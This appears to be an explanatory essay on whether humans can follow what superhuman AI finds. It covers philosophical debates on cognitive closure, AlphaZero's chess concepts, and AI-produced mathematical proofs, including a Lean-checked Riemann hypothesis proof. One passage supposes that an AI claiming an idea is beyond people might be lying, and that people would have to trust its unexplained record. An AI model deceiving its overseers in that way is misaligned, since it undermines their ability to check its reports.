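Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, called the same condition "epistemic boundedness" and thought that no mind could escape it. He argued that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020, *The end of science?*). If he was right, AI systems have such limits too. But a built-in structure need not exclude anything important. For example, a typewriter can print only the characters on its keys, but it can type any book in English.

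### Dennett's reply

In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of a book by McGinn, the philosopher Daniel Dennett was not persuaded by the example of the monkey. A monkey cannot understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it cannot understand the question either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. Dennett asked for a real creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand its answer. McGinn had mentioned people blind from birth, who he thought could not grasp what it is like to see red, but Dennett replied that McGinn had assumed this without arguing for it.

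Dennett also noticed a tension in the views of Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who both thought that some problems were permanently beyond people but celebrated the brain's ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. If people can understand every sentence, Dennett asked, why can't they understand the sentences that state the solutions? This argument is inconclusive, because someone can follow the grammar of a sentence about Hilbert spaces without knowing what a Hilbert space is. A solution might also be too long for anyone to read.

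His point about questions is better. Someone who sees an AI produce a strange result can always ask how it did so, whereas no chimpanzee asks how an air conditioner works. People can ask this even about subjects that nobody has thought of yet, so they would at least know that there was something to explain, though they might never understand the answer. McGinn imagines a mind that wonders about melting ice but can never form the idea of a molecule. Such a mind is at least a coherent possibility, even if nobody has found a real one. People also could not ask about an effect they had not noticed.

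### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. What they call representational understanding is having an accurate theory of something, while intuitive or psychological understanding is the feeling that a theory makes sense. Either can occur without the other. Medieval astronomers had an excellent intuitive grasp of the theory that the sun goes round the Earth, but the theory was false. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to calculate very accurately how particles will behave, but hardly anyone can make intuitive sense of a theory in which a particle can be in two places at once.

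Boudry and colleagues give a simpler example, the tesseract, which is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, but they cannot picture it the way they picture a cube.

McGinn's evidence is mostly about intuition. He writes that when people think about consciousness and the brain, the "head spins in theoretical disarray". Vlerick and Boudry reply that scientists could find the true theory of consciousness even if it made everyone's head spin for ever. Likewise, engineers with an accurate theory can calculate whether an AI's plan will work even if they don't find the theory intuitive, so a plan isn't beyond human understanding merely because it defies intuition.

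Boudry and colleagues add that closure is more plausible for a bare brain than for one with tools. Dennett had already remarked that nobody could do long division, let alone calculus, with an unaided brain. People use instruments to detect ultraviolet light, which they cannot see. No climate scientist could work out the behaviour of the atmosphere in their head, and probably no single physicist understands everything that went into finding the Higgs boson, but a community of physicists with computers does. Boudry and colleagues therefore doubt that science will ever reach a point it cannot get past. They think it more likely to slow down, with each step taking more effort than the last.

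Intuition can improve too. The ideas that the Earth moves and that tiny organisms can kill people at first seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does now. Experienced physicists often sense that a quantum calculation is wrong before they can say why, while beginners have to trust the mathematics.

Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares a problem closed to human minds must show that no possible combination of tools and collaborators would help. Nobody could show that, or that some combination will always help, so the argument establishes only that closure is unproven. The appeal to tools is also less convincing when the tool is an AI. Astronomers think about what they see through a telescope, but a system that did all the thinking itself might leave its users with no more understanding than before. If people count as understanding whatever their tools understand, nothing an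 AI discovers could ever be closed to them, even if no human could follow it.

### The cost of brains

The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, grants that tools have greatly extended human thought but doubts that they have given people any wholly new kind of mental ability. He notes that brains use more energy per gram than any organ except the heart and the liver, and that very few species have evolved much capacity for abstract thought. He infers that for most animals the benefits of this capacity do not justify the energy it uses. Natural selection should therefore have given humans only the mental abilities they needed to live as omnivores in African forest and savannah. If a complete science required an ability that was no use there, humans would probably lack it.

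This reasoning would also have implied that humans could not do modern physics. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens note that no human has ever travelled near the speed of light or lived beside a very massive object, and they conclude that the species will never understand curved space-time. Humans later came to understand it, although their brains have hardly changed since the imagined visit.

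Wolpert makes an exception for abilities that are side effects of useful ones, but that exception has to cover a great deal, including the abilities behind the last century of physics. He suggests that people got so far because their tools, from writing to computers, helped them build better tools. He also suspects that the gap between what people needed to know on the savannah and what they know now, however large it looks, may be a "small divot" compared with everything they can never know.

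### An induction over species

Wolpert also offers a statistical argument. Every other species that has ever lived is deficient in the sense that it could never understand some of human science. Nobody can say whether humans are also deficient, because nobody knows what they might be missing. Wolpert proposes to estimate the probability that they are by applying Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next case from earlier ones, to the other species. He gives no figures.

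Suppose that every species has the same unknown chance of being deficient and that, before anyone looks, all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If *s* out of *n* species turn out to be deficient, the probability that the next one is deficient is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

With no observations, the rule gives 1/2. If every species observed is deficient, *s* equals *n*, and the chance that the next one is *not* deficient is 1/(*n* + 2). Based on the seven other living species of great ape, the probability that humans are deficient would be 8/9, or about 89 percent. Wolpert speaks of billions of species, and with even one billion, humans would have only about one chance in a billion of being able to understand everything.

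The rule treats species as independent cases, like repeated tosses of one coin, but species are related. Chimpanzees and bonobos inherited their brains from a common ancestor that lived only one or two million years ago, so they hardly count as two separate pieces of evidence. If all other species lack science because their common ancestors did, a billion species might count as little more than one observation, and the rule gives a probability of 2/3 for one observation.

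A bigger problem is that no other species has science. If we used the same rule to predict whether humans have science, it would wrongly give them one chance in a billion, because a billion other species have none. If only species with science count, there are no other cases to learn from, and the probability stays at its starting value of 1/2.

A species that could understand everything would also find every other species deficient, and by this calculation it would conclude that it almost certainly was too. The evidence would look the same whether or not humans have such a limit, so it cannot help decide the matter. Wolpert himself calls the argument crude.

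He argues more plausibly that the range of mental abilities across all species has grown over evolutionary time, and that if this continues, future organisms will have abilities that no living species has. However, a new ability need not bring ideas that other species cannot understand. No human can catch moths in the dark by listening for echoes, but people have worked out how bats do it and built sonar.

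### Finite strings of symbols

Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of human mathematics. Every proof is a finite series of statements, each a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Physicists write their theories in mathematics, so the theories have the same form. So does ordinary language, which people developed for purposes such as boasting after a hunt. Some writers think it remarkably lucky that human language can express the laws of nature. Wolpert compares this to an ant that can describe the world only in scent trails and thinks itself lucky that the universe requires just that. Mathematics may seem to fit reality so well only because people cannot conceive of the parts it does not fit.

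Wolpert takes a similar view of category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes nearly all the others in terms of objects and the connections between them. He suggests that its broad reach may reflect the limits of mathematicians' minds rather than, as its admirers might suppose, an underlying simplicity in mathematics itself.

One reply is that finite strings can describe infinite things. For example, a short formula determines every digit of pi, though the digits never end. Wolpert answers that such formulas only refer to infinite things, which no human mind takes in directly. That seems right, but referring to them has been enough for people to prove theorems about them.

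For AI, the more important reply is that digital computers also work with finite strings, of zeros and ones. If finite strings cannot capture some part of reality, a digital AI could not capture it either. Wolpert's argument therefore gives some support for premise 4, that there are effects humans cannot conceive, but no reason to think that a digital AI could reach them.

The same is true of his appeal to hierarchies of imaginary computers, in which each computer can solve problems that none of those below it can. Nobody knows how to build anything above the bottom level, the Turing machine, which is the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer. As far as anyone knows, the largest data centres and people with pencil and paper are all on that level.

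### Questions that nobody could ask

Later in the essay, Wolpert asks about limits that Dennett's reply does not cover. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot ask a question or even conceive that questions exist. Wolpert wonders whether there is something just as necessary for understanding reality that humans cannot conceive of. This would differ from ordinary ignorance, in which we understand a question but don't know the answer. For example, nobody will ever know how many cells there were in a particular dinosaur that lived 90 million years ago, but anyone can understand the question.

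He tries to imagine a mathematics beyond human reach. Its proofs might have infinitely many steps, extend in several dimensions instead of running in a line, or depend partly on chance. He admits that he can describe such a mathematics only in finite English sentences, so he can suggest what it might be like without being able to understand it.

Wolpert thinks the question can be investigated. He suggests people might learn something by building a computer more powerful than a Turing machine, connecting their brains to new devices, learning to communicate with whales, or hearing from extraterrestrials. They could also ask their successors, genetically altered humans or advanced AI, who he expects will exist within 50 to 100 years.

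If an AI said that some idea was beyond human understanding, that alone would not settle much, because the AI might be wrong, might have explained the idea badly or might be lying. It would be better evidence if several independently built systems could teach the idea to each other and then pass practical tests that required it, while the most capable people still failed after years of good teaching. Even that would not be conclusive, because a better teacher might still get the idea across.

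### Deutsch's case for universality

The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of universality, the thesis that any mind able to form explanations can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he divides his argument into a part about hardware and a part about software.

The hardware half of Deutsch's argument starts from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, and Deutsch holds that the brain is one, limited only by speed and memory. People can extend both, because any technology that lets a machine think faster could also speed up human thinking. Deutsch rejects the objection that certain ideas require special hardware, as some people suppose love does. He argues that any special part of a brain works by exchanging electrical and chemical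 signals with the other parts, so a device that computed the right signals could do the same job.

The software half is whether people can acquire the right programs, which they do by learning. Deutsch mentioned a colleague who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to train, though nothing in his brain prevents him from learning it. Patel objected that, according to a literacy survey, more than a fifth of American adults cannot add up a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether such people could ever explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, unless they had brain damage, but that they would have to learn much of a culture they had never absorbed, as his own relatives had to when they were forced to emigrate.

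Deutsch's remarks about apes reveal a gap in this argument. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a fully human intellect if someone changed its connections neuron by neuron. If so, apes already have good enough hardware, yet no ape can learn quantum theory. Universal hardware therefore does not guarantee that a mind can learn every idea. Humans would also need software that can turn itself into whatever program an idea requires. Deutsch identifies this with the ability to create explanations, which he thinks a mind either has or lacks. The history of science fits his view, since people have come to understand a great deal that was of no use to their ancestors. But it would also fit a limit that nobody has reached yet.

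The astronomer Martin Rees thinks there may well be a limit to what humans can understand. He wrote in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) that some aspects of reality might require a "post-human intellect", just as Euclid's geometry is beyond monkeys. He anticipated the argument from universal computers and answered that being able to compute something doesn't mean being able to grasp it. In a later essay quoted in Scientific American's *Is science infinite?*, Rees suggested that people might first reach the limit with very complex systems, such as their own brains.

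Deutsch makes a stronger charge against Rees in a passage from his book, quoted in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*. He argues that computers will help if people fail to understand something because they lack speed or memory. To claim that no computer could help, he says, is to claim that the world cannot be explained, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told John Horgan that he also rejects the idea that aliens are running our universe as a simulation, because he considers it supernatural.

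McGinn and Rees do not have anything supernatural in mind. A monkey cannot understand electrons, but electrons obey natural laws and other minds can understand them. Horgan, a science journalist, argues in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* that Rees's view is the more scientific one, because humans evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But Deutsch is right that using closure as an explanation is dangerous, because "humans cannot understand this" could excuse any failure to explain anything, much as "the gods willed it" once did. Deutsch told Patel that anyone who declares something impossible should explain why, and McGinn's explanation did not persuade Dennett.

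Deutsch also considers the possibility that the laws of physics contain a function no computer could evaluate. Physicists could still name it *f*(*x*) and study its properties, and would be limited only in what they could predict. He admitted to Patel that no experiment could prove his general view wrong. The same seems to be true of the claim that some idea is closed to humans in principle, since another explanation might always succeed where earlier ones failed. The question remains unsettled and may be impossible to settle.

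### A thousand years of reading

Universality comes with the condition "given enough time and memory", which matters a great deal in practice. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 300 days a year, reads 36 million words a year. That person would need a thousand years to read an explanation of 36 billion words. On Deutsch's view humans can understand such an explanation, and Vlerick and Boudry would not call it closed either, because they use the term only for limits that hold in principle. But nobody lives long enough to read it all, so it is closed in practice.

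People have ways to deal with an explanation too long for one person to read. They can summarise it, and following an explanation is usually much quicker than finding it. Students learn in a year the calculus that took mathematicians generations to develop. People can also divide the reading. If an explanation would take one person a thousand years to read, a thousand readers could finish it in a year, though each would know only a thousandth of it. If the plan being explained depended on how a detail in one reader's share affected a detail in another's, somebody would have to notice the connection. With enough such connections, the readers would spend most of their time talking to each other.

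Some explanations may be hard to shorten. An account of why a drug works, for example, might depend on thousands of interacting genes with no simple pattern behind them. A person can hold only a few things in mind at once, and writing the rest down would not let them see how it all fits together.

Deutsch answers that people could upgrade their brains. Patel doubted this would be easy, and an upgrade would not help anyone who had to judge an AI's plan by next week. So even if universality is true, a fast enough system could produce more explanation than anybody has time to follow.

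### Which of Yampolskiy's steps hold

Roman Yampolskiy has argued that nobody can exactly predict a superintelligence or fully understand one. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that an advanced AI could not explain some of its decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. One of his examples is a program that weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant. An explanation with only the two most important facts is incomplete, but the applicant would learn very little from a list of all hundred with their weights.

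He supports this with a result about compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so no method can shorten all eight without giving two of them the same shorter string. The same holds for strings of any length. Some decisions might therefore have no full explanation shorter than the whole program and its data.

The mathematics is correct, but it does not show that the decisions people care about are among those that nobody can shorten. People also rarely need a full account of what happened inside the system. In Yampolskiy's own example of a good explanation, a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. A player can check those moves without knowing how the program found them. Someone judging a plan mainly needs to know why it will work, which may be much simpler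 than how the system came up with it.

Yampolskiy also compares a superintelligence talking to people with an adult telling a small child where babies come from. The adult simplifies or makes something up. This shows that explanations can fail when minds differ, but the child can usually understand the real answer ten years later. He then suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, because nobody has ever scored so high. But an IQ score only ranks people against each other and doesn't measure which ideas they can understand. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, and there are far too few people in the world for anyone to be that exceptional.

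Yampolskiy also argues from the theory of automata, which are simple mathematical models of computers. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot check whether the brackets match in every possible expression, because enough nested brackets will exceed the number it can count. A machine with unlimited memory can check this. Yampolskiy suggests that humans compare to superintelligence as the weaker machine compares to the stronger one, but he grants that the two would be equal given infinite time. This is again closure in practice, and his case for it is good. A system that could keep a trillion items in mind might well give explanations that people could never finish following.

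Yampolskiy's weakest argument is from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy pairs decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this pairing may not preserve what the decisions mean, and if it does not, his conclusion about decisions does not follow. Also, a computer that has reached a decision did so in a finite series of steps, however tedious they would be to read.

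### Acting on what nobody understands

People can use things they do not understand. Horgan points out that physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense, and it has led to lasers and semiconductors. Surgeons have operated under general anaesthetic since the 1840s, though no one can yet fully explain how the drugs take away consciousness. If an AI designed a treatment that no human could ever grasp, doctors could still give it to half the patients in a trial and see whether more of them recovered than in the other half.

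People can run such a trial only if they can conceive of the effect. A dog can learn that a certain car ride ends at the vet's without knowing anything about engines, but it cannot notice that it has a new legal owner, even though this may determine where it spends the rest of its life.

Even when people can see that something works, they may not know when it will stop working. In the eighteenth century British naval surgeons learned that lemon juice prevented scurvy, but nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s the navy changed to lime juice, which contains much less of the vitamin, and in 1876 scurvy crippled a British Arctic expedition. An engineer who understands a bridge can calculate what load would break it before any lorry crosses. People relying on an idea they could not understand would have to find its limits by trial, which would not help if they could not recover from the first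 failure. They could ask the AI what the limits were, but they would have to trust its record because they could not follow its reasons.

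## Whether people can follow what superhuman AI discovers

AI systems already outperform every human in a few fields, so we can ask how much specialists understand of what these systems have found. Chess and mathematics are especially useful cases because success in them does not depend on anyone's understanding. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a proof is either valid or not.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

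AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games. According to the essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, it trained for less than 24 hours before it decisively beat Stockfish, the reigning computer champion. It lost 24 of their 1,200 games.

Experts can follow most of AlphaZero's play. It rediscovered openings that people had used for hundreds of years, and according to the essay, an expert can usually explain why one of its moves is a good candidate, though not always why it is better than the alternatives. Moves that baffle experts are rare, and many of them make sense after the expert plays out a few continuations. AlphaZero has had a modest influence on human chess. Players push the h-pawn, at the edge of the board, a little more often, and they are slightly less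 afraid of giving up pawns to restrict an opponent's pieces. On this account, AlphaZero wins mostly by doing what good players already try to do, but more accurately and consistently. However, when DeepMind's researchers examined its neural network, they found many quantities they could not interpret, along with others that matched human concepts.

Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find some of this unfamiliar knowledge and teach it to people. They described their method in more detail in an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023):

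1. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. For any chess position, each layer of AlphaZero's network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction among these numbers, which they could write as a vector *v*.
2. To extract a concept, they looked for the vector with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ that met a set of constraints. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the entries of *v*, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. They used AlphaZero's search through possible continuations as well as its network, so that they could find concepts that motivate a whole sequence of moves.
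3. They filtered the concepts for novelty. They compared the network's numbers for AlphaZero's own games with its numbers for human games, and kept a concept only if it contained information that was missing from the human games.
4. They filtered the concepts for teachability. They tried to teach each one to another AI system that did not have it, and kept it only if it helped that system with a task.
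5. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, each a position with AlphaZero's solution.

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters tried to solve puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and took another test. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often on the second test.

In one puzzle, most players would capture on h5 with the rook and keep attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero moved its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Any club player knows what regrouping is, and here it was the only plan that kept AlphaZero's advantage. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that broke with traditional principles, and they suspect that human players have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in a given position.

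The queen move looks like an unforeseen option, since strong players can see the point once someone shows them what follows. Move 37 in the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol may have been closer to an unrecognisable one. It completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and people at first struggled to grasp the idea behind it. But chess and Go players know all the rules and can see the whole board, so the only new facts anyone can give them are continuations they haven't worked out. Unrecognisable options should be more common in fields such as medicine, where even the best specialists don't know all the rules.

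The study had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from realising that the puzzles rewarded unusual moves. The tests measured agreement with AlphaZero, not results in later games. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small.

The teachability filter matters most to the question of whether some options are beyond human understanding. If AlphaZero has concepts that neither people nor another AI could learn, the filter would probably have removed them before the grandmasters saw any puzzles. A concept that another AI could learn but people could not might have passed the filter, and the improvement in overall scores does not show that the grandmasters learned every concept. The study is therefore good evidence that people can learn some of the AlphaZero concepts they don't already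 have, but it cannot show how many.

### How much room there is above the best human

Chess players have a numerical measure of skill, the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player's opponent is rated *D* points higher, the player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 700 points, 10^1.75 is about 56.2, so the weaker player should score 1/57.2, or about 1.7 percent. That is equivalent to one draw in every 29 games and a loss in all the others.

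This makes it possible to estimate the headroom in chess, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect chess machine would be rated about 3600. The ratings in the table are his, except AlphaZero's, which is an estimate from the forum essay. The scores are calculated with the formula.

| Player | Elo rating | Expected score against Magnus Carlsen at his peak |
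|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 300 | Less than 0.001 percent |
| Expert | About 2100 | 1 percent |
| Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever | 2882 | 50 percent |
| AlphaZero | About 3500 | 97 percent |
| Best possible player | About 3600 | 98 percent |

Carlsen is about 2,500 points above a beginner and about 700 below perfect play. Vinding adds that computers needed more than four decades and a million times more computing power to go from beating a novice to beating Garry Kasparov. He argues that this is the opposite of what Eliezer Yudkowsky's scale, which puts the village idiot close to Einstein, would predict.

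But a small gap in ratings can still mean almost complete dominance, as the 1.7 percent shows. The ceiling may also have more to do with chess than with intelligence. Most experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, nobody can beat a player who never makes a losing mistake, just as nobody can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, and ratings cannot rise much further. A reader of the forum essay proposed comparing noughts and crosses, chess and Go in order of how rich their strategies are. This might suggest that superhuman play looks stranger in richer games, and most of what people care about is richer than Go.

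The essay also uses chess to examine how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. It values a pawn at about 200 Elo points. On that basis, starting without a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points, to 1500, and a player with that rating should score about 0.3 percent against a grandmaster rated 2500. This estimate is calculated, not drawn from actual games, and it may underrate AlphaZero. It assumes that a pawn is worth the same number of points at every level of skill, and that a program without its queen would play as it normally does. A program designed for such games could set traps that a human is likely to fall into. Still, no amount of skill can overcome some handicaps. A player with only a king, for example, cannot win, because a king cannot give checkmate.

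The essay concludes that a superintelligence asked to make more paperclips would give recognisable advice, such as investing in good equipment and building factories near energy and materials. That seems reasonable for paperclips, which people already know how to make well, but less convincing where people don't know the relevant facts. Chess had no undiscovered laws for AlphaZero to exploit, so it has no equivalent of the tenth-century householder's air conditioner.

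### Proofs that nobody can read yet

In mathematics, AI systems have produced some results that specialists understood quickly. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about the distances between points. Quanta Magazine calls the result innovative but says that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks, which they could hardly have done without understanding it. A later batch of results from OpenAI included a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object that nobody had been sure existed. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), the computer scientist Henry Yuen, who had worked for years on another problem in that batch, calls the group simple and easy to describe. Both results look like options that people had not foreseen but could understand.

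The results that OpenAI released on 6 October were much harder to follow. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that there were 372 of them and that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that, for a problem about satisfying many constraints at once, it can be extremely hard to find even a poor approximate solution (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

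Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. After a first look at the new proof, she told him that it depends on a completely new code. Codes in this field are ways of writing information redundantly, so that a few spot checks are likely to expose any errors. This one was neither the long code nor the short code, which specialists had relied on. She called it "some alien craziness" and said that it used a bizarre recursive construction.

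She also complained that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why this was possible despite known impossibility results. A specialist who saw the plan and remembered those results might well have dismissed it. OpenAI had also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If experts would have rejected the plan until they learned that the proof had passed this check, the plan was an unrecognisable option.

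However, much of the difficulty came from bad writing. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what a central part of it claimed, and the model pieced the answer together from all over the paper. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote that most of the October papers were hard to read even for experts. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Anthropic's Claude model for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch expects people to understand the proofs and write enlightening accounts of them, but he thinks this will take time.

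There may also be an easier proof of the same theorem. Aaronson quotes Moshkovitz as saying that one might be based on what she considers a more natural code. Quanta Magazine reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof. The strangeness of the AI's proof is therefore not evidence that every proof of the theorem must be strange.

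In almost all these cases, people could conceive of the effect and lacked only the means. They had posed the questions themselves and often expected the answers. Aaronson writes that nobody seriously doubted one of the October theorems, that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. One exception was a question he and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it could consult a suitable source of ordinary yes-or-no answers. The answer is yes, though most specialists expected no. Even then, people understood the question. As long as AI companies point their systems at famous open problems, the results can reveal means that people had not conceived, but not effects.

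A theorem's statement is often far easier to follow than its proof. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. The determinant adds and subtracts certain products of the numbers, while the permanent adds the same products with no minus signs. For a grid with *n* rows, the determinant needs only a modest number of additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about e^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps, where *c* is a constant, and OpenAI's proof gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, although the best known method takes about 2^*n* steps. The two proofs probably differ in more than their exponents, and comparing them may help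 people see which ideas the theorem needs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is the starkest example of the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The hypothesis is that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that, as a consequence, the distribution of primes never strays too far from the expected pattern, even though primes seem to appear at random.

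On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain it. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, announced that they had full confidence in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

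- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, found the proof valid.

People can do all these checks without knowing any of the ideas in the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

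The written version of the proof is about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge first said that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the proof longer for fun, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). A specialist who needed an hour for each page and read for eight hours a day, 300 days a year, would take 25 years to finish it. So in practice most people can't follow the proof as it stands, even if universality is true. But Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

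People also have some understanding of the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of how he found it. He began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. A number theorist cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

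The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which searched much further ahead than a person can. This would be surprising, because the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In October Tao still thought the problem was beyond AI and suggested that humans and AI together might make progress around 2050.

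If Zador is right, number theorists could understand the parts of the proof, but the arrangement of those parts is too large for any of them to take in. That would make the proof at least an unforeseen option. We could tell whether it was also unrecognisable only if someone had shown specialists an outline beforehand and asked whether it would work. Tao's forecast does not settle this, because it was about what AI could achieve, not any particular plan.

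Mathematicians have often shortened and clarified difficult proofs after finding them. In his lecture at this summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining results and finding the right proof for each. That work has begun. Hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk by Jack Thorne in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. The fact that nobody has grasped a proof within two weeks does not mean it is ungraspable.

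Some philosophers of mathematics think a proof that people don't understand is worth much less than the headlines suggest. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof, because it then gives them a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Someone who accepts the Riemann proof because it passed Lean's automated check is trusting the software.

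This describes well what mathematicians have lost, but De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that readable proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that people had written this proof for human readers, and that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

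A checked theorem is also safer to use than most things people do not understand. The navy's lime juice failed because nobody knew what had made lemon juice work. A theorem includes the exact conditions under which it holds, so people can know its limits without understanding the proof. A computer cannot check each step of a plan for a new drug or machine as it can check a proof, because nobody has a complete list of the laws that govern, for example, a human body. If an AI proposed a treatment as baffling as the code in the Unique Games proof, doctors could not find out overnight whether to believe it.

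### Ideas that may exist only inside models

People can at least read the symbols in a proof that an AI system writes. The system may also use ideas internally that it never expresses.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, distinguish this possibility from a milder one, which Artiles and colleagues call the "alien space of science". This space consists of research directions that make scientific sense but that existing research communities are unlikely to come up with. A field might neglect an idea because it combines two subjects that nobody studies together. Scientists could understand and test such an idea as soon as someone stated it. Such ideas are unforeseen options almost by definition, and a system that searched for them could be very useful without ever producing anything that people could not follow.

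Pierucci and colleagues consider a stronger possibility, which they call a "xeno-representation": a distinction that a language model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. Researchers might find the pattern of activity inside the model, measure when it occurs, and change it to see how the model's behaviour changes, but still be unable to say what the pattern represents.

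They support this idea with a counting argument based on standard results about infinite sets. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so in principle someone could number all possible descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on. A property of a model's internal states amounts to the set of states that have it. In an idealised model with infinitely many possible states, there are more such sets than whole numbers, so some properties must have no description.

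The mathematics is sound, but the same reasoning applies to a thermometer. If temperature can vary continuously, almost all sets of temperatures have no finite description, but this doesn't show that a thermometer responds to properties of the weather that people cannot conceive. The argument is about properties that could exist in principle, and a device may use only a tiny, simple fraction of them. Pierucci and colleagues agree that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question.

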